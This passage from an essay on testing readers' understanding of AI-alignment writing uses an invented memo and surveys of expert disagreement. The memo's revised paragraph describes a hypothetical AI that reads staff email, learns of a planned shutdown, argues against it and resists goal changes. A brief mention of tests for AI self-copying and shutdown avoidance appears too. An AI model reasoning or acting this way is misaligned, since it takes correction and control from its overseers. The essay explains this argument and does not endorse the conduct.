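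After revising, the writer needs a new reader. The aide has now spent half an hour thinking about AI and shutdown, and may understand the second draft because she remembers the first. Similarly, the proofreaders in Warren and colleagues' experiment were worse at spotting unclear sentences once they had learned about the subject. A writer who can find only three suitable readers should test three successive drafts, each on a different reader, instead of showing the first draft to all three.

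### Why "was that clear?" is a weak question

Asking readers whether the draft was clear is much quicker, but they can answer only from their own sense of having understood it, and the listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment felt just as sure when they had misunderstood. Readers who feel lost may still say yes, to be kind or because they suspect the fault is theirs. A no is more informative, but it doesn't identify which sentence to change.

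Asking for comments is better, though classroom research gives little reason to expect much from it. Stuulen, Bouwer and van den Bergh studied feedback between classmates in secondary schools and found no relationship between the comments students received and the quality of their revisions. They cite a 2020 meta-analysis in which such feedback had a small positive effect. Students who comment on a classmate's essay are often no better at writing than its author, and may suggest changes that don't help. The aide may likewise be no better than the writer at explaining alignment, but a reader test only requires her to show how she reads the memo. If she does propose a change, such as cutting the paragraph on customers, the writer should ask why. She may not have understood why the customers were there, and a sentence connecting them to the argument could then be a better solution.

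### How many readers are enough

A common rule of thumb in software testing is to use about five people. How well that works for a draft depends on how common its problems are. If a share p of the intended readers would trip over a certain sentence, the chance that at least one of n readers trips over it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of all readers who have the problem | 1 reader | 3 readers | 5 readers | 10 readers |
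|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

Three readers will probably reveal anything that confuses half the audience, and five will usually reveal what confuses a third of it. Schriver counted problems that affected as few as 3 readers in 30. A writer would need about 22 readers for a 90 percent chance of seeing a problem that rare even once. Few people writing a memo or a blog post will test that many, and few need to, because small tests are best at finding the sentences that confuse the most readers.

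The formula holds only if the readers are a fair sample of the audience and the test reveals every problem a reader has. Three friends from the same law firm may all know the same things, so they tell the writer less than three strangers would. When readers misunderstand something without showing it, the chance of finding the problem is lower still.

Small tests are much better at finding problems in a draft than at showing that it has none. If five readers all understand a sentence, it could still confuse as many as 45 percent of the audience, because five randomly chosen readers would all come from the other 55 percent about 5 percent of the time. So a writer can trust a small test that finds a problem, but shouldn't claim that a text is clear just because it passed one.

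A difficulty may also be peculiar to one reader. Schriver ignored any problem that fewer than three people had, but that threshold is too high for a writer with only a few readers. It makes more sense to consider how much text the fix would add. A clause is worth adding even if only one reader in ten needs it, while a new page of background should probably wait until a second reader gets stuck in the same place.

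### An invented test of one paragraph

The aide in this example and her remarks are invented. She reads the memo's written-out passage on shutdown, about the system that finds customers.

| Where she is | What she says | What went wrong | What the writer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chooses its actions by how much it expects them to help" | "Okay, so like our scheduling software." | She takes the condition to cover ordinary programs | Say that the system makes its own plans, and that most software doesn't |
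| "it has a reason to stay on" | "So it's scared of dying?" | She supplies a motive the argument doesn't need | Say that staying on is useful for finding customers and that no fear is involved |
| "copying itself to another computer" | "That's a movie." | She doubts the example, and the doubt spreads to the premise | Use a more ordinary example |
| "corrigible" | "Meaning they can fix it if it breaks." | She reads the term as being about repairs | Put "willing" in the definition |
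| Restating the argument | "AI won't let us turn it off, and they've run tests that prove it." | She has lost the condition about instructions and misread the tests | Move the condition next to the conclusion, and give the tests their own paragraph |
| The spam filter | "I guess it would fight back too." | She still thinks the argument is about all software | The first change should fix this, and the next reader will show whether it does |

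The aide never said she was confused. If the writer had asked whether the passage was clear, she could honestly have said yes, and would then have told her office that tests had proved AI won't let people turn it off.

Her remark about the movie differs from the rest because she understood the sentence and didn't believe it. The writer could defend the example with evidence, but the premise only needs a system that can make shutdown harder in some way, so it is easier to pick another one. After the changes, the passage might read:

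> Most software follows fixed instructions, but developers can also build AI systems that make their own plans to reach a goal. Suppose a company has one that plans how to find new customers. It will find more if it stays on, so a plan that keeps it on is better. This is true for nearly any other goal too, and the system doesn't need to fear death for it to be true. If the system can read the staff's email and send messages, it might learn that they intend to switch it off and try to talk them out of it. It also has a reason to stop people from giving it a different goal, because then it would no longer look for customers. Whether it acts on these reasons depends on how much it cares about following instructions, and training it to find customers doesn't by itself make it care. So developers can't assume that such a system will be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut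 it down.

The sentence about changing the goal closes a gap that the writer had found earlier by working backwards from the conclusion. The aide had passed over that gap without comment. A reader test doesn't replace that kind of check, because readers often don't notice that a premise is missing if they have never heard of it.

A second invented reader, an aide from another office, gets the spam filter right and mentions instructions when restating the argument. But at the sentence about email he asks, "Why would anyone give it access to that?" The revision introduced this problem. The writer could add that companies connect such systems to email to contact customers, and then look for a third reader.

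### Language models as stand-in readers

A language model can read a draft of the memo within seconds at any hour. Whether it can replace the aides as a test reader depends on what the writer needs from the test.

Models should be good at marking terms, because the task requires little insight into newcomers. It only requires knowing that "corrigibility" is rare outside a few communities and that "agent" has a special meaning in one of them. LessWrong's glossary tool was already picking out terms in 2024, and users complained more about its explanations than its choices. The results should be better if the writer also gives the model something the intended reader has written, such as the image researcher's last two papers, and asks which terms in the draft don't appear there or appear in a different sense.

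Predicting where a newcomer will get lost is harder for a model, because its training included the canon. If a writer asks a current model to restate the sample sentence, it will almost certainly produce something like the plain version, including the reason that the sentence leaves out. It can supply that reason because it has learned the argument from other texts, as forum regulars have. Its correct restatement is therefore hardly any evidence that the memo contains what a newcomer needs, while one from the aide is good evidence.

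Telling the model to answer as a legislator's aide who has never heard of alignment may not solve the problem, since telling people to concentrate on someone else's perspective didn't cure them of the curse of knowledge. Models may do better than people at this, because they have learned from a huge number of questions and mistakes that beginners have posted online, and few experts have seen as many. But a model could also produce a stereotype of a beginner, who stumbles over every long word and then follows the reasoning perfectly. The aide did more or less the opposite. To be worth trusting, a stand-in reader would have to predict mistakes like those made by the recruits in Britton and Tidwell's study, some of whom thought a failed bombing campaign had been a great success.

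*Revising with Humans and AI* found that students writing in English as a foreign language revised their essays better after feedback from AI, while students who had feedback from a teacher did better on a new piece of writing. The new task was another story much like the first, so the teachers' advantage may not carry over to other kinds of writing. The study also tested advice from an editor rather than a simulation of a confused reader. Still, the result fits with Schriver's finding that students who learned from confused readers could apply the lessons to texts no reader had yet complained about. A writer who accepts a model's corrections may end up with a better memo without learning much about aides.

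Many writers already ask models about missing background. The University of Jyväskylä's *AI in writing process prompts for editing phase and obtaining feedback* suggests that students ask a model whether readers will be surprised anywhere and need more background or more connections between ideas. But a model can nearly always suggest something to add, and a writer who follows every suggestion will end up with a text so long that specialists stop reading.

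A better request has the model use its background knowledge rather than ignore it. The writer can ask it to list every step from the first premise to the conclusion and quote the words in the draft that state each one. If it can't find words to quote for a step, the draft has probably skipped that step. Given the sample sentence, it should report that nothing there explains why a system would resist shutdown. The writer still has to decide which missing steps the aide needs, and a few real readers can help with that.

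Writers who want to know how far to trust a model's predictions can score it as Schriver scored students. They take a draft that they have already tested on people, have the model predict which sentences caused trouble, and count its hits and false alarms. Suppose a draft has 40 sentences and readers had trouble with 10 of them. A model that flags 20 sentences, including 8 of those 10, has a hit rate of 80 percent, which sounds impressive. But it has also flagged 12 of the 30 harmless sentences, a false alarm rate of 40 percent. A standard measure of how well it tells the two kinds apart is

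d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Flagging sentences at random would give a score of about 0, however many the model flagged, and a model that kept the same hit rate but flagged only 3 harmless sentences would score about 2.1.

With only ten troublesome sentences, one more hit or miss changes the hit rate by ten percentage points, so it is better to combine results from several drafts. The drafts should also be unpublished, in case the model has already seen readers' comments on them. Good results on drafts for aides are weak evidence of how well the model would do on drafts for machine learning researchers, whose misunderstandings are different.

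## Telling missing background from real disagreement

The aide who said "That's a movie" understood the sentence about copying but didn't believe it. More background might have changed her mind, or it might have given her better reasons for her doubts. Many capable people reject alignment writers' arguments, so the writers often have to judge whether a reader's disagreement comes from missing background. Attributing it to inferential distance, meaning that the reader hasn't learned enough yet, is flattering to the writer and sometimes correct.

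### Do people who know more worry more?

In Field's survey, few machine learning researchers knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, and those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" (r = −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises.

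The correlation doesn't give that idea much support. Squaring −0.23 gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who find the first article silly tend to stop reading.

Safety researchers are an extreme case, because many of them chose their work because they were worried about AI. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against about 3.3 for academics and engineers. If these eight or so people also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, that alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, so they could account for most of Field's result.

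Vael Gates's interviews come closer to an experiment, because Gates gave people some of the background and followed up later. In early 2022 Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or a similar conference. Of these, 76 percent had heard of AI safety but only 41 percent of AI alignment. Five to six months later, 51 percent of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

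These are self-reports, and there was no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed. Someone who enjoyed a long conversation may be inclined to say it mattered. A "lasting effect" could also be a clearer idea of why the argument is wrong. The new actions at work are harder to explain as politeness, but only about one person in seven reported any.

Gates also asked interviewees what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to make sure nobody shuts them off. That wording is close to the plain version of the sample sentence, and interviewees who didn't understand it could ask for an explanation. Their opinions were still divided. The most common objections were that developers wouldn't give a system an objective that creates such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Both are objections to particular premises,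 and defining more terms wouldn't answer them.

Newcomers can change their views a lot in an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

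| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.)

This looks more like the effect of hearing a persuasive case for the first time than like newcomers filling in missing background. If missing background had made them skeptical, they should have started with lower estimates than people who knew the arguments, but there was no significant difference. Afterwards, the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the people who knew more.

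The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already about 50 percent. The study had no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and some people may have felt they should report more worry after listening to him. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so we can learn very little about experts from the study.

### People who know the arguments and still disagree

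Short texts do much less. Field gave each respondent one of four readings, each of which took under five minutes. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI. Opinion shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to show that any of the readings had an effect. Only 87 people, about 22 per reading, got past this part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The readings were also too short to close a gap of several inferential steps.

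Some respondents had understood what they read. One objected to a specific step, saying the text extended a trend line without allowing for a plateau.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes a similar test on the American public. Each person saw one of eleven short arguments. In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate of the danger, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. One argument, a decoy, said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether they understood the others.

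In an earlier round, the group listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Writers who blame missing background for disagreement usually mean their own side's background, but newcomers haven't heard the other side's either.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more demanding test. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had failed to persuade each other about the risk from AI. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments. So in spring 2023 the Institute brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI to work through the question for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened.

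The Institute asked the skeptics to read a long series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century, and most of them joined question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring.

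At the end of the collaboration described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. A commenter pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, but that the skeptics' version left this out. The full report quotes only one concerned participant making the point, so it may not have mattered much to the group.

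The researchers also judged how well the lists matched themselves. They never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants complained that it hadn't. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks. Still, if missing background were the main cause of the skepticism, 80 hours should have moved the skeptics by more than 0.02 percentage points.

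We can't generalize from the study to typical readers, because the Institute picked people who disagreed strongly. The skeptics had already taken part in one tournament about these risks without being persuaded, and anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would probably have changed their mind by then.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the concerned group expected this around 2045. The skeptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Such a reader could find each of the memo's five premises 80 percent likely and still give the whole chain only a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵),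 if the premises are independent. Writing out the steps doesn't answer this objection, and may strengthen it by showing how many there are.

Some people also disagree with Yudkowsky even though they know his arguments very well. In a long written chat in late 2021, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed how suddenly AI might become far more capable. Yudkowsky suggested that learning specifics about general intelligence would predictably move people away from certain comparisons with biology. Ngo answered that his own experience had been the reverse. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would leap ahead because humans had, but he came to agree less as he learned the details. He concluded that the human leap owed a lot to a sharp cultural shift, which AI training wouldn't repeat.

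In September of that year, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI progress would be gradual, as Christiano thought, or would come in a jump. They didn't lack facts. During the chat, Christiano calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend a Go-playing system had been, and raised his estimate from about five or six to about ten. That was a concession to Yudkowsky, but it didn't change the larger dispute.

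Some inferential distance remained even between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano could describe how Yudkowsky saw the question, but he later wrote that he didn't understand one of Yudkowsky's objections or the comparison that went with it.

Missing background probably explains much of the indifference among people who have never heard the arguments, but little of the disagreement between people who have studied them for weeks or years. The evidence for the second claim is better because it comes from people who had to show what they had understood.

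### When the missing step is the disputed one

A reader can stall at a step that the writer left out and that the reader wouldn't accept if it were stated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found signs that this is common. They had language models break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI into conclusions and premises. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 percent relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left out only 9 percent of their factual premises, but about a third of their causal premises, which are claims about what leads to what.

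Causal premises were also the most common point of conflict over existential risk, accounting for 40 percent of the underlying disagreements between optimists and pessimists. Forecasts accounted for 26 percent, and claims about current facts for 19 percent.

The models filled in unstated premises by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent, so a muddled argument could look like a sound one with an unstated premise. Most of the guests had also never debated each other, and might have settled some of these conflicts if they had. But the sample sentence fits the pattern, because the step it skips is a causal claim that experts dispute. A writer may be right to tell a puzzled reader "you're missing a step", but the reader may still reject that step after seeing it.

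Skeptics sometimes have to supply the other side's steps themselves. In the 2025 LessWrong dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi reports often asking people who expect AGI soon to spell out their reasoning, mostly without success. So Tsvi writes out the argument for them: AI systems keep succeeding at new kinds of task, and though they may still do badly at truly novel ones, current research will soon fix that because the trend will continue. Tsvi then asks why the trend should extend that far and offers several possible answers, such as that AI needn't be creative itself if it can help human researchers reach AGI.

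The other participant, Abram, put the chance of rapidly self-improving AI by 2029 at around 50 percent, and explained one argument for it. Language models had gone from writing like elementary school pupils to writing like graduate students in about six years, so it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at the human level. Tsvi replied that the models learn mainly from what humans have written, which is a good reason for progress to stop there. Abram agreed that this defeated the argument as written, and argued instead that companies had twice changed their training methods in ways that raised the limit, and could do so again.

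This disposed of one argument and left a narrower question about training methods, though it didn't settle when AGI will arrive. Once someone has stated a step in their argument, readers can also check it against events. Tsvi relied partly on AI doing badly at novel work, but by March 2026 Kestin and Soares could cite a novel AI contribution to theoretical physics, which is evidence against that part of Tsvi's case.

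### When distance becomes an excuse

One LessWrong commenter, after rereading Yudkowsky's posts, realized that inferential distance matters to listeners too. When an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or even seems ridiculous, listeners should consider that they may lack some background. The commenter thinks it "much more likely that the gaps are due to inferential distance" than to a flaw in the argument.

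Whether that is so depends on how often arguments of that kind are sound. Let s be the share that are sound, a the chance that an outsider sees a gap in a sound one, and b the chance that an outsider sees a gap in a flawed one. Once the outsider has seen a gap, the probability that the argument is sound is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose outsiders see gaps in half of all sound arguments and in 90 percent of flawed ones. In a settled part of biology, where perhaps 95 percent of experts' arguments are sound, an argument that seems to have a gap still has a 91 percent chance of being sound. In a field where only half of experts' arguments are sound, the chance is 36 percent. These figures are invented, but as long as flawed arguments are more likely to seem to have gaps, seeing one should always leave an outsider less convinced.

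The commenter's rule therefore works for evolution but fails where experts contradict each other. A newcomer who applied it to the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky would have to presume both were right.

Experts' forecasts don't clearly justify the presumption either. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The questions were short-term and several weren't about AI, so the results don't show which group is right about 2100.

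Skeptics also take a shortcut when they treat superforecasters' doubts as decisive. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's results argued that if an argument fails to move smart people with good predictive records, it is nowhere near good enough. Superforecasters built most of those records on questions that resolved within a couple of years, so their doubts are only some evidence against a claim about the next 75 years.

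Writers misuse the idea of inferential distance when they keep raising the amount of study they require. Another reader of the forecasters' results suspected that the skeptics hadn't thought deeply enough to judge the argument. Someone else replied that they themselves had probably spent hundreds of hours on the subject and found the skeptics' points pretty good. A writer who considers both 80 hours and hundreds of hours too few is treating agreement as the only proof of understanding, so no objection can count.

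A writer may also have a reason to leave out a step in an argument. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to build AGI, and that publishing them would be a disservice to the world if they were correct. He may well have been sincere, and even wise to withhold them, but a reader can't give much weight to a step nobody can examine. Soares, who was moderating, took Ngo to be asking Yudkowsky either to clarify his claim about what the specifics would show or to back down from it.

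Readers who always blame themselves when an argument confuses them accept arguments they can't restate and pass them on, as Yudkowsky's listener did with Bayes's theorem. They also don't mention the gaps they notice, some of which may be real mistakes in the argument.

To use the idea of inferential distance honestly, a writer has to name the missing concept or step, explain it, and predict how the reader will respond. If the reader can then use the concept correctly and still makes the same objection, missing background wasn't the cause of the disagreement.

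### Three questions for a reader who objects

If the researcher who works on image classifiers reads the memo on shutdown and thinks it is wrong, the writer can ask them to restate the argument, name the step they reject, and say what would change their mind.

The writer judges whether her restatement is accurate and has to be fair, because it is easy to keep insisting that she hasn't quite got it. One safeguard is to accept her version unless the writer can say in a sentence what is wrong with it. The writer should also restate her objection until she is satisfied, because she knows more about training neural networks than most alignment writers do, and the writer may be the one who lacks background.

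Next she says which premise she rejects, which the written list makes easy. She may think that ordinary training does make a system care enough about instructions. If she accepts every premise but not the conclusion, the writer may have skipped a step. Or she may distrust long arguments in general, as many of the skeptical forecasters did. In that case she disagrees about method and isn't confused.

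The hardest question is what would change her mind. A vague answer doesn't prove that she has misunderstood, because two people can understand each other very well and still have to wait years for evidence that could settle their disagreement. The forecasters spent eight weeks looking for events by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer to agreement. One of the best they found was a testing organization reporting that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

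The writer should also be able to tell the reader what would count against the argument. A writer who can't is in a poor position to tell readers that they need more background. Christiano, for example, pressed Yudkowsky for some prediction, short of the end of the world, on which their views would differ, and complained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have one.

Four invented readers of the memo show how the answers might come out.

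| Restatement | Step rejected | What would change their mind | Likely cause | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It would be afraid of dying." | "Machines don't have feelings." | "Proof that it's conscious." | Missing background | Explain that staying on is useful to it with or without fear |
| Accurate | "Training would make it care about instructions." | "Well-trained systems that keep resisting." | Disagreement about a premise | Give the test results and say that experts dispute the premise |
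| Accurate | "None in particular, but I don't trust arguments this long." | "A demonstration." | Disagreement about method | Lead with evidence, and shorten the chain if possible |
| "It'll resist because of instrumental convergence." | None; the reader agrees | Not sure | Missing background | Ask why it would resist |

Missing background is easiest to overlook in readers who agree. In Kestin and Soares's survey, people who had heard only a little about the arguments gained the most confidence in their estimates. Their confidence rose 0.8 points on a five-point scale within an hour, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Some had no doubt learned a lot, but Kestin and Soares didn't ask them to explain anything.

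Some readers resist because of what their peers think, not because they lack background or disagree. A LessWrong commenter who had worked in a large company's AI lab recalled that colleagues treated any mention of these risks as a distraction, rude, and a sign of belonging to the wrong crowd. The forecasters gave a milder hint of this, since one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. A reader who says "I'd worry if people in my field did" may be conforming, or may reasonably be treating colleagues' judgment as evidence. In either case, a respected colleague's account of the argument might help, while a better definition of "utility function" won't.

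If the image researcher restates the argument well, rejects a particular premise and can say why, the writer should stop explaining and put her objection in the memo, next to the premise it challenges. Other readers who know how training works will probably think of the same objection.
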